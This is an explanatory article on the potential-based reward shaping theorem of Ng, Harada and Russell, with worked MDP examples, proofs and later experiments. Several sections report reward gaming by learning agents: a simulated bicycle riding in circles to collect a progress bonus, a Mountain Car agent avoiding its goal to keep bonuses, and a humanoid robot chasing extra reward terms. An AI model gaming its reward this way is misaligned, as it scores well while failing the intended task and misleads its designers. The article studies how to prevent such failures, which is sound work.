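# The Ng–Harada–Russell potential-based shaping theorem and reward identifiability

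## Reward shaping and its failures before 1999

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the task's designer assigns to each step. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so designers often add smaller rewards for partial progress. This is called reward shaping. However, the agent sometimes finds a way to collect these extra rewards repeatedly without ever doing what the designer wanted.

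In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one family of extra rewards never changes which behaviour is best. These rewards are built from a "potential", a function that gives each situation a number. They also proved that no other extra rewards carry this guarantee for every task. The theorem also bears on the reverse problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour. Because different rewards can produce the same best behaviour, even perfect observation may not single one out. Researchers call this the question of reward identifiability.

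Ng, Harada and Russell developed the theorem in response to failures that designers had encountered by 1998. Understanding those failures requires the standard model of a task.

### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. A chain of five states is enough to show all of these. The computer scientist Toryn Klassen drew the one below in 2016 for a presentation of the paper by Ng and colleagues.

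A bicycle stands at s₁, the first of four places in a row, s₁ to s₄. The goal, s₀, is beyond s₄. The agent can go forward or back, except at s₁, where it can only go forward. The transition probabilities, also called the transition dynamics, give the chance of landing in each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. Here each probability is 0 or 1, but on an icy road a push forward might succeed only 80% of the time. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the bicycle got there.

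The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition. Every move between s₁ and s₄, in either direction, has a reward of −1. The move from s₄ into the goal has a reward of 100 and ends the task.

The return is the sum of the rewards along a ride, in which later rewards may count for less. It is written R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and a ride straight from s₁ to the goal returns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. With γ = 0.9 the same ride returns about 70, because the 100 comes three steps after the first reward and shrinks to 72.9. Discounting favors finishing sooner and keeps the sum finite when a task has no end.

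A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state, and its value V^π(s) is the expected return from starting in s and following the rule. The Q-function asks about a single choice. It is the expected return from taking action a now and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) ],

where E stands for the average over the possible next states. Take the policy "always forward" in the chain, without discounting. At s₂ the action forward has a Q-value of 98. Going back has a Q-value of −1 + 97 = 96, because the bicycle pays for the step back and then for the step that makes it good.

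An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in expected return from any state. In the chain, the optimal policy is "always forward." The Q-function of an optimal policy is written Q\*, and knowing it is enough to solve the task, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest Q\* value. The agent starts without Q\* and has to estimate it from experience.

### Why designers add rewards

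The amount of experience the agent needs depends heavily on how often it receives informative rewards. Suppose that only reaching the goal gives a reward and all other steps on the chain give zero. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every attempt returns zero, and it has no grounds for choosing forward over back. If it moves at random, it needs 16 moves on average to reach the goal from s₁, which is four steps away. This average grows with the square of the distance, so a goal 100 steps away takes 10,000 moves. Random exploration is far less effective in tasks that punish error. If a single wrong move ended the attempt, an agent choosing between two moves at random would get through twenty steps about once in a million attempts.

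Jette Randløv, then a doctoral student at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, worked on teaching an agent to balance a bicycle in simulation. The agent received the bicycle's lean, how fast the lean was changing, and the angle and motion of the handlebars. At each time step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and could also shift its weight. Its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. Randløv (1998) reported in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") that none of the first 151 rides of one run got further than seven metres. Over 40 agents, an agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

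Randløv attributed the slow pace partly to sparse feedback. If an agent turns the handlebars one way, then the other, then back, and falls, it is hard to tell which turn caused the fall. The learning algorithms of the time kept a fading record of recent choices and spread each reward or punishment over them, typically with a half-life of around 35 time steps. This helps with recent mistakes but does little for a wrong turn made ten minutes earlier.

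But Randløv also pointed out an advantage of sparse feedback. The trainer only has to specify which outcomes are good and which are bad, and doesn't need to know how to bring them about. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned by playing more than a million games against itself, with a reward only at the end of each game. By 1995 it was close to expert strength, and in one opening position it had found a better move than the one experts played. Any hint about how to play would have introduced the experts' habits into its training.

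Most designers cannot run a million attempts, or cannot count on even one lucky success, so they give the agent hints. They replace the reward R with R + F, where the shaping reward F is given for signs of progress. The name comes from animal training. A trainer who wants a pigeon to peck a disc first rewards it for turning towards the disc, then only for approaching it, and finally only for pecking. The trainer stops rewarding each early stage once the pigeon has mastered it. A shaping reward in an MDP usually has no such schedule, so the agent can keep collecting it by repeating the early stages.

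Robot soccer shows why the hints are tempting. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) used genetic programming to breed a team of eleven programs for the simulated league of the 1998 RoboCup, a soccer tournament for AI systems. Genetic programming recombines and mutates programs and keeps those with the best scores, so the score serves the same purpose as reward in reinforcement learning. They argued that if the score counted only goals, finding a team that scored even one goal would be "a needle in a haystack search problem". They therefore gave credit for getting near the ball, kicking it and keeping it in the opponents' half.

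Soccer robots still learn from shaped rewards. The robot in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) earns a bonus of 10 for a goal, plus smaller rewards for approaching the ball, moving it closer to the goal and facing it.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to stay upright and reach a goal. A beginner that can barely balance will almost never reach a distant goal by accident, so it would have learned almost nothing from a reward given only on arrival. In their first experiments, they therefore added a reward for driving towards the goal, but no penalty for driving away from it.

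The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm attributed this to the reward function rather than a failure of learning, writing, "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The agent earned extra reward on the half of each circle where the bicycle headed towards the goal, and rode the other half without penalty. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, each lap took the bicycle 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then 40 metres back, so the agent could keep earning the reward without making overall progress. Circles of a certain size are also physically very stable on a bicycle, which made the behaviour easy to keep up.

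The two researchers eventually got their agent to the goal, and concluded that reward functions of this kind need very careful design. The case is an early example of reward gaming, behaviour that scores highly on the reward given while failing the intended task. It is instructive because the extra reward looks so sensible. A good rider does head towards the goal, and the reward measured this correctly. The failure arose from what the rider could do between one reward and the next.

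### The failure in numbers

The same mistake can occur in the chain, where its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the designer tries to speed the agent up by giving it an extra reward of 3 for each forward move between s₁ and s₄, and changes nothing else.

| Move | Task's own reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, between s₁ and s₄ | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Back | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| From s₄ into the goal | 100 | 0 | 100 |

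The straight ride now returns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 instead of 97, so the bonus does make the right behaviour more attractive. But a lap of one step forward and one step back, which earned −2 under the task's own reward, now earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1 and leaves the bicycle where it started. An agent that makes k laps and then rides to the goal collects 106 + k, so another lap always increases its return. Without discounting, the agent therefore does best by never reaching the goal, however large the reward for reaching it.

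For undiscounted tasks, Ng and colleagues assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state, and an agent that shuttles forever violates this assumption. But the failure also occurs when the assumption holds. If the ride has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending after each move, every policy eventually stops, yet shuttling between s₁ and s₂ has an expected return of about 501, compared with about 106 for heading to the goal.

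A discount factor of 0.999 produces the same two figures, because discounting a reward and making it less likely to arrive reduce the expected sum in the same way. Stronger discounting prevents the failure in this chain. At γ = 0.99, shuttling is worth only about 51 and going to the goal about 103. The two are worth the same near γ = 0.995, but this threshold depends on the size of the goal reward. If the goal reward were 10 instead of 100, the agent would turn back at any discount factor above roughly 0.954. A designer who chooses γ for other reasons, such as making distant rewards matter in a long task, can therefore cause the failure without changing the bonus.

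A small bonus is safe only when every step carries a known penalty. In the undiscounted chain, if each forward move earns a bonus of b, a lap yields a net reward of b − 2, so any bonus below 2 is safe. In a task with no step penalty, even a forward bonus of 0.01 gives every lap a positive net reward, and without discounting, repeated laps eventually earn more than any prize.

Andre and Teller used a more careful version of this approach with their soccer team. They ranked their goals and scaled the scores so that each outweighed all the less important ones combined. Getting near the ball counted for at most a thousandth of a point and kicking it for at most a hundredth, while the result of the match was worth tens of points. Once a team had learned to score goals, the small credits had practically no influence on which programs survived. The team still learned well enough to finish in the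 middle of the rankings at RoboCup-98, with a win, a loss and a draw. But the scheme relies on each score having a ceiling for the whole game. A player that approached the ball, backed off and approached it again to the same distance gained nothing the second time. The bicycle's reward had no such ceiling, and neither does an ordinary shaping reward given at every step.

Capping each reward does not limit the total. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) rewards a humanoid robot for sending the ball fast towards the goal, and caps that reward at 6.0 so that the robot cannot exploit it with excessively hard kicks. Such a cap removes the incentive to overdo a single action, but it would not have helped with the bicycle, which kept collecting modest rewards indefinitely.

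Other patches close a particular loophole. The 2026 soccer robot normally loses reward for moving away from the ball, which closes the loophole that the circling bicycle exploited. But a good dribble also sends the ball away from the robot, so the designers had to suspend this part of the reward whenever the ball was advancing towards the goal. They could write this exception because they already knew what good dribbling looks like.

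On the chain, anyone can compute the best policy with and without the bonus and compare the two. In a task that needs a learning agent, the designer cannot make this comparison, because a designer who could compute the best policy would not need to train one. The designer often does not know the transition probabilities either, and so cannot list the loops in which an agent might get caught. Designers therefore need a way to tell which extra rewards are safe without knowing the optimal policy.

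## What the 1999 theorem says and how it is proved

Ng and colleagues found a condition that a designer can check by looking at the extra reward alone, without knowing the optimal policy or the transition probabilities. The extra reward F must be the change in a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem holds for any function Φ. In practice, a designer gives higher potentials to states that look closer to the goal, so the agent gains reward when it makes progress and loses that reward when it moves back. Adding an F of this form is called potential shaping. The bicycle's reward did not have this form, because it had no penalty for moving away from the goal.

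### The two directions of the theorem

Let M be the original task with reward R, and let M′ be the task with the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor but with reward R + F.

The first half of the theorem is that the potential-based form is sufficient to preserve optimal policies. If F has the form above, M and M′ have the same optimal policies for every reward R and all transition probabilities.

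The other half of the theorem is necessity. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) restate it in *Robusta*, if F is not potential shaping, then for some transition probabilities and some reward R, every optimal policy of M′ is suboptimal in M.

Necessity means that only potential-based shaping is safe for all dynamics. Many other extra rewards are safe for some dynamics, and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against reading necessity to mean that they all do harm. For example, a small forward bonus is safe on the undiscounted chain only because each step carries a penalty. Unlike potential shaping, the bonus requires the designer to know about that penalty.

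### Repairing the chain

We can repair the forward bonus of 3 by giving the places s₁ to s₄ the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. There is no discounting, so the shaping reward is the new potential minus the old one.

| Move | Task's own reward | Potential shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, between s₁ and s₄ | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Back | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| From s₄ into the goal | 100 | 0 | 100 |

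The agent still gets a bonus of 3 for each step forward, but it now loses an extra 3 for each step back. A lap of one step forward and one step back gives a total reward of 2 − 4 = −2, as in the original task. The straight ride returns 106 and a ride with k laps returns 106 − 2k, compared with 97 and 97 − 2k without shaping. Shaping adds 9 to the return of every ride, and this 9 is the potential of the goal minus the potential of the start.

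No potential can produce the forward bonus alone, because Φ(s₂) would have to exceed Φ(s₁) by 3 and also equal it.

### Why potential shaping is safe

The chain's constant 9 is an instance of a general cancellation. Suppose the agent passes through the states x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)].

The term γΦ(x₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(x₂). Only γ³Φ(x₃) − Φ(x₀) remains. Over T steps, the same "telescoping" leaves

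γ^T Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀).

If γ is below 1 and the task goes on for ever, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(x₀). If γ = 1, every policy eventually reaches the same final state s₀, and the total is Φ(s₀) − Φ(x₀). In both cases the total depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. (Discounted tasks that stop after finitely many steps need a further condition on the final potential, which later researchers worked out.)

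Shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the rest of the ranking also stays the same.

Ng and colleagues proved sufficiency through the Q-function, which shows what happens to each single choice. The optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

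Q\*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. The line is therefore the Bellman equation of M′, with Q\* − Φ as its solution. The equation has only one solution, so the optimal Q-function of the shaped task is

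Q′(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s).

When γ = 1, this requires the final state to have zero potential. A designer can always ensure this by adding a constant to Φ, which does not change F without discounting.

In any given state, shaping subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the value of every action, so it cannot change which action is best. On the chain, going forward from s₂ was worth 98 and going back was worth 96. Lowering all the potentials by 9 gives the goal a potential of 0 and s₂ a potential of −6. The shaped values are 104 and 102, so going forward is still better by 2.

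The same identity holds for the Q-function of any policy, optimal or not. A policy whose return is 1 below the optimum in M′ is therefore also 1 below the optimum in M. This matters in practice because learning agents often stop at a good but suboptimal policy.

### Why the formula contains the discount factor

If the shaping reward omits γ and is just the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), an agent can gain reward by moving back and forth. Suppose that place A has potential 0, its neighbour B has potential 10, and γ = 0.9. Going from A to B gives a reward of 10, and going back gives −10. The −10 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −9, and each round trip gives a net gain of 1. Repeating the trip for ever has a discounted return of about 5.3, which is enough to distract an agent from a small or distant prize.

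With the correct formula, going from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Going back gives −10, which is discounted by one step to −9, so the round trip's total is zero.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) gives the discounted shaping reward for a loop of L steps from state s as (γ^L − 1)Φ(s). For a round trip from B, this is (0.81 − 1) × 10 = −1.9. The agent cannot avoid a loss by acting differently. Its discounted total is −10 whether it moves to A and stays there, receiving −10 at once, stays at B and receives −1 at every step, or shuttles between the two for ever. If the potential at B is −10 instead, the signs reverse and the round trip from B earns 1.9. Bahrpeyma therefore cautions against the common statement that loops earn no shaping reward. They can earn some, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

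### Why any other extra reward can fail

The necessity proof starts with an attempt to build a potential from F. If the attempt fails, the failure is used to construct a task in which adding F to the reward leads to a suboptimal policy. The version here assumes that γ = 1 and that F depends only on the two states, not on the action. It follows the proof for games with several players in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014), which Lu, Schwartz and Givigi modelled on the 1999 proof.

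Let s₀ be the final state. Set Φ(s₀) = 0, and for every other state s set Φ(s) = −F(s, s₀). All moves straight into s₀ then fit the potential formula automatically. If all other moves fit it as well, F is potential shaping. If F is not potential shaping, there must be a move from some state u to some state v that does not fit, which means that F(u, v) differs from Φ(v) − Φ(u). Replacing Φ by its definition, this says that

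Δ = F(u, v) + F(v, s₀) − F(u, s₀)

is not zero. Δ is the shaping that the agent collects by going from u to the end through v, minus the shaping that it collects by going there directly.

The proof then uses a task in which the agent at u has exactly these two routes. One action leads straight to s₀, and the other leads to v, where every action leads to s₀. The task's own reward is Δ/2 for the direct route and zero otherwise.

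| Route from u | Return in M | Return in M′ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Δ/2 | F(u, s₀) + Δ/2 |
| Through v | 0 | F(u, s₀) + Δ |

If Δ is positive, the direct route is better in M and the detour is better in M′, each by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the reverse holds. In both cases, M and M′ have different unique best choices at u, so no policy is optimal in both.

For example, if u is s₁, v is s₂, and each state has a direct path to the goal with no bonus, then the forward bonus of 3 gives Δ = 3. The direct path from s₁ has a true reward of 1.5 and the detour through s₂ has none, but the bonus makes the agent take the detour.

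If u and v are the same state, the detour becomes an action that keeps the agent in place with probability 1/2 and otherwise takes it to the end. An agent that keeps choosing this action stays in place once on average, and the returns are the same as in the table. With discounting, Lu and colleagues multiply the shaping on the second leg of the detour by γ.

An F that depends on the action is easier to rule out. If F gives a larger reward for getting from s to s′ by action a than by action b, we can construct a task where both actions lead from s to s′, a has a true reward of zero, and b has a true reward of half the difference between the two shaping rewards. Action b is optimal under the true reward, but a is optimal once F is added. A potential-based F avoids this problem because potentials depend only on states, so both actions get the same shaping reward.

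### The scope of the theorem

A weakness of the necessity result is that its proof uses hypothetical transitions from s₁ and s₂ to the goal, which a designer may know are impossible. The 1999 proof allows any state to lead to any other, but a robot in a building cannot jump from one end to the other. A designer who knows this might hope that some shaping rewards that are not potential-based become safe.

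*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that partial knowledge of the dynamics often does not allow any other kind of shaping. It assumes that the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, but nothing else about the dynamics. In a grid world, for example, the designer may know that the agent can only move to neighbouring squares, but not where the walls are or how often a move fails. Potential shaping is still the only extra reward that preserves the optimal policies in every task consistent with this knowledge, provided that the agent might be able to choose between next states. More exactly, if s′ and s″ are both possible successors of s, there must be two different actions, one that could lead to s′ and one that could lead to s″.

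Their argument assumes γ < 1 and starts from a task whose reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal in that task, so a safe F must leave every policy optimal. The agent must then collect the same total shaping reward from a given state whichever path it takes. If we write this total as −Φ(s), it equals the shaping reward for the next move plus γ times the total from s′, so F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping. Jenner and colleagues compare this to a conservative force such as gravity, where the energy needed to get from one point to another does not depend on the path.

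Their conclusion is weaker than the 1999 one in one respect. They show that any other F changes the set of optimal policies in some task, but not that the old and new sets are disjoint.

The same paper contains a practical test for whether F is potential shaping. F passes if all two-step routes with the same start and end states have the same total discounted shaping. The test is valid when any two moves out of a state can lead to a common state one step later, and it does not require knowing the task's own reward.

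Potential shaping can change the optimal policy if the potential grows without limit. Ng and colleagues rule this out by assuming a finite number of states. Jenner and colleagues give an example on an infinite line, where the agent starts at 0, goes left or right and can never turn back. An extra reward of 1 for each step right and 0 for each step left makes going right more attractive, yet it fits the potential formula, with a Φ that grows roughly like 1/γ^n at the nth place to the right. This growth cancels the discounting, so the term γ^T Φ(x_T) does not shrink to zero.

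The theorem also covers only changes that add the same F regardless of the task's own reward. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is another safe change, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This doesn't contradict the necessity result, because doubling R amounts to adding F = R, which is harmless when the task's own reward is R but could change which policies are optimal in a task with a different reward.

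Some other changes are harmless under all dynamics because the original reward has a special structure. Suppose that an agent can always wait, that waiting earns zero reward whatever happens next, and that every other action earns a negative reward. The optimal policy is to wait, and it stays optimal if the designer triples some of the negative rewards and halves others. Or suppose that only one action in one state earns any reward, and that it earns 10 if it has one outcome and 1 if it has another. Swapping the 10 and the 1 changes how much each policy earns but not how the policies rank, because the return still depends only on how often and how early the agent takes that action. In general, scaling and potential shaping cannot produce either of these changes. A designer who knows the transition probabilities exactly can make even more harmless changes, which becomes important when researchers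 infer rewards from behaviour.

### Choosing a potential: the 1999 experiments

Because every potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, the designer can choose one for its effect on learning. Ng and colleagues suggest aiming for Φ = V\*, the expected return of the optimal policy from each state. On the undiscounted chain, V\* is 97, 98, 99 and 100 at s₁ to s₄, and 0 at the goal. With these potentials, every step forward has a total reward of 0, including the last one, and every step back has a total reward of −2. The best action is then the one with the highest immediate reward, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. Lu and colleagues derive the same property for games, and add that a designer normally cannot calculate V\* without a complete model of the task, so a rough estimate is the realistic aim.

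Ng and colleagues tested such estimates in a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent could try to move north, south, east or west. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of −1, without discounting, so the value of a state was minus the expected number of steps to the goal.

To estimate this number, they reasoned that an agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step from most places, so they set the potential to minus the row-and-column distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a 10 × 10 grid, the start is 18 squares from the goal, so its potential would be −22.5. They compared learning with no shaping, with this potential, and with half this potential. The halved potential is off by a factor of two as an estimate, but the theorem still guarantees that it leaves the optimal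 policy unchanged.

In another experiment the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal is a poor guide here, because the next flag may lie in the opposite direction. The potential instead depended on the number n of subgoals already reached:

Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where t is an estimate of the number of steps needed and 5 counts the four flags and the goal. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is, on average, halfway to its next subgoal. The potential starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with each flag, so the agent gets a reward for each flag and none for moving about in between. A potential must be a function of the state, so the state had to include which flags the agent had already collected. Without that record, the agent could not have told a square it crossed before the first flag from the same square after it. Ng and colleagues also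 tried a more finely tuned estimate.

The distance potential suited the 1999 grids unusually well. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that these grids had no walls, so distance along rows and columns was also the length of the shortest path. In a maze, the same potential can draw the agent into a dead end close to the goal. But according to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, Ng and colleagues held in the 1999 paper that shaping can help even when the potential is very different from V\*.

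## How shaping developed after the theorem

After 1999, researchers studied how a potential affects a learner, and how far the guarantee extends beyond the setting of the original proof.

### Shaping as a first guess

In 2003 Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what a potential does to agents that learn Q-values. Such an agent starts with an initial estimate for each state and action and corrects one estimate after every move. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, the correction is a fraction of the error

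R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

which is the gap between what the move turned out to be worth and what the agent had estimated.

Suppose that one agent receives the shaped rewards. Another receives only the task's own rewards, but its initial estimates for each state s are higher by Φ(s). Their errors are

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) for the shaped agent, and

R + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)] for the other.

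Both lines contain the same terms, so the two agents make the same correction after every move, and their estimates for s always differ by Φ(s). They also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, as most such learners do.

In the repaired chain, for example, lowering all potentials by 9 gives s₂ a potential of −6 and s₃ a potential of −3. A shaped agent whose estimates are all zero goes forward from s₂, receives −1 + 3 = 2, and has an error of 2. An unshaped agent that starts with estimates of −6 at s₂ and −3 at s₃ has the same error on that step, −1 − 3 + 6 = 2.

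A potential is a first guess about the value of each state. The guess speeds up or slows down learning depending on how good it is, but the agent corrects it with further experience. An agent that stores its Q-values in a table doesn't need shaping, because the designer can write the guess into the table. Setting the initial Q-values is harder with a neural network, which has no such table.

The equivalence also means that a potential can fail because of the initial Q-values it is added to. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) tested the ideal potential V\* in a 25 × 25 grid where only reaching the goal earned a reward. As on the chain, the best moves had a shaped reward of 0 and all others a negative one. Agents with initial Q-values of 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after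 100,000 training steps. At 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent keeps trying others. At −1, even a poor action can turn out better than expected, so the agent repeats it.

### Advice about actions, and a flawed conversion

Because advice often concerns which action to take as well as which state to reach, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to state-action pairs in 2003, with the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The discounted sum of these rewards still telescopes, but it now leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. If two actions have true values of 10 and 8 and potentials of 5 and 0, their shaped values are 5 and 8, so the agent must add the potentials back before comparing them.

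In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko allowed the potential to change during learning. Their shaping reward is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where the subscript gives the time at which the agent reached the state. The terms still cancel, because the agent loses the same amount when it leaves a state as it gained when it entered. A designer can therefore improve the potential while the agent is training.

Harutyunyan and colleagues combined the two extensions in 2015. They wanted to let an adviser hand out any bonus A(s, a) and have an algorithm find a potential to match. Their method learns a Φ for which

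γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a)

on average, so that the shaping reward eventually equals the bonus. They argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent has nothing to add back and can simply follow its shaped Q-values. This should have raised suspicion, because it would make every bonus safe, including the one that sent the bicycle in circles.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The agent must add back the current potential Φₜ(s, a), which is no longer zero once learning has begun, rather than the initial one. The original experiments did not reveal the problem because they used only good advice.

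Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice in a two-by-two grid. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and the adviser gave 1 for every move away from it. Over 50 runs, the 2015 method failed to converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help. The corrected version did converge, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. As Φ became more negative during training, the amount the agent added back counted against the advised actions.

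Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. It biases the agent towards the advised actions, and this bias shrinks to zero over a fixed number of episodes. The agent learned faster with good advice and recovered from bad advice. However, the researchers made the bias last 50 episodes for the good adviser and 5 for the bad one, which a designer cannot do without knowing the quality of the advice.

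### When a task ends

An agent gives up a state's potential only when it leaves that state. When a task ends, the agent never leaves the last state, so it keeps that state's potential. The tasks in the 1999 proof avoid this problem, but many practical tasks can end in several different states.

Suppose an agent chooses once between two endings with true rewards of 1 and 0. The starting state has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting.

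| Ending | True reward | Potential | Total after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The agent now prefers the bad ending, even though the shaping reward has the correct form. Giving every final state a potential of zero fixes this by restoring the totals of 1 and 0. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits Marek Grześ with extending the theory to tasks of finite length in 2017.

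With discounting, it is not enough for all final states to share the same nonzero potential, because the leftover term γ^T Φ depends on how long the agent took. Müller and Kudenko point out that the final potential must also be zero when a training program cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. This is easy to overlook because the state at the cut-off may be an ordinary one in the middle of the task.

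### Experiments with a running robot, a car and a video game

Most early tests of potential shaping used small grids. In 2023, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested it on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run at commanded speeds (*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*). The base reward covered speed and turning, with penalties for effort, jerky movement and falling. Three extra terms encouraged an upright body, a height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. They trained the robot ten times with the base reward alone, ten times with the extra terms added directly at every step, and ten times with those terms used as potentials.

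All three versions learned to run within 1,000 rounds of training, and potential shaping was only slightly faster. Its advantage was that performance depended less on the weights chosen for the extra terms. When Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, the robot's performance with potentials changed little. With large direct rewards, the robot pursued the extra term at the expense of running. Even at the tuned weights, it held its body at 0.596 metres with direct rewards, almost exactly the suggested height, and at 0.639 metres with potentials.

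This was not strictly potential shaping, because the learning algorithm used a discount factor of 0.99 while the shaping formula used γ = 1. The researchers chose 1 because training was unstable otherwise. The difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals the correct shaping reward plus 0.01 × Φ(s′), so at every step the robot also received one hundredth of the next state's potential as a reward. This extra reward is small, but it removes the theorem's guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

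The experiment also shows that learners in practice can fall far short of the perfect learner the theorem assumes. Robots trained on the base reward alone often ran with their legs turned inward, and the shaping corrected this. If every robot had reached an optimal policy for the base reward, correct potential shaping would not have improved their gait.

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) compared safe and unsafe shaping in Mountain Car, a standard test problem. A car in a valley must first drive up the opposite slope to build enough momentum to reach a flag. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. The researchers trained neural-network policies with PPO, a common algorithm, using ten random seeds for each condition.

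A bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley helped the car climb higher early in training. The agent then learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the bonuses. Using the same distance as a potential removed this incentive but did not help the agent learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the car lost reward whenever it rolled back, even though it has to roll back to solve the task.

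The third version based its potential on the greatest distance the car had reached at any time in training, smoothed so that a lucky swing did not count fully at once. This potential depends on the agent's history rather than its present state, so rolling back does not lower it. The agent learned to reach the flag sooner than without shaping and did not game the reward.

Lidayan and colleagues proved a different guarantee for this version. For every margin ε, there is a point in training after which the best policy under the shaped reward is within ε of the true optimum. This holds because the potential never falls and the width of the valley limits how far it can rise, so its later increases must become arbitrarily small, as must any advantage they give a worse policy. Before that point, the shaped reward can still favor a policy that falls short of the optimum by more than ε.

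They also applied the idea to an algorithm that learns how to learn. It had to find a good strategy for ten pulls on two slot machines, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A direct bonus for pulling whichever machine had paid out first taught the algorithm to stick with that machine even when it was the worse one. When the count of those pulls was used as a potential instead, the algorithm found the optimal strategy, and found it faster than without shaping.

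Preserving the optimal policy can also make learning harder. Forbes and colleagues tested several safe methods in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where an agent seldom finds a reward by chance, so researchers usually add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. One safe method let the agent collect these bonuses and subtracted them all on the last step to meet the condition on endings. Because of discounting, this final penalty becomes very large in a long game. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, cancelling a bonus worth 1 at the start takes a penalty of about 23,000. In the trial runs, agents trained this way never scored a point.

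Other safe methods also did worse than the plain bonus, although for the fading bias of Behboudian and colleagues the difference was just short of statistical significance. Forbes and colleagues then designed a method that changes the bonus only when it would reverse the agent's preference between actions. A version that phased in these corrections during training beat the plain bonus over 20 runs. It relies on the agent's own estimates of value, so its proof needs further assumptions about how accurate those estimates are and what learning converges to.

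### Step-by-step rewards for language models

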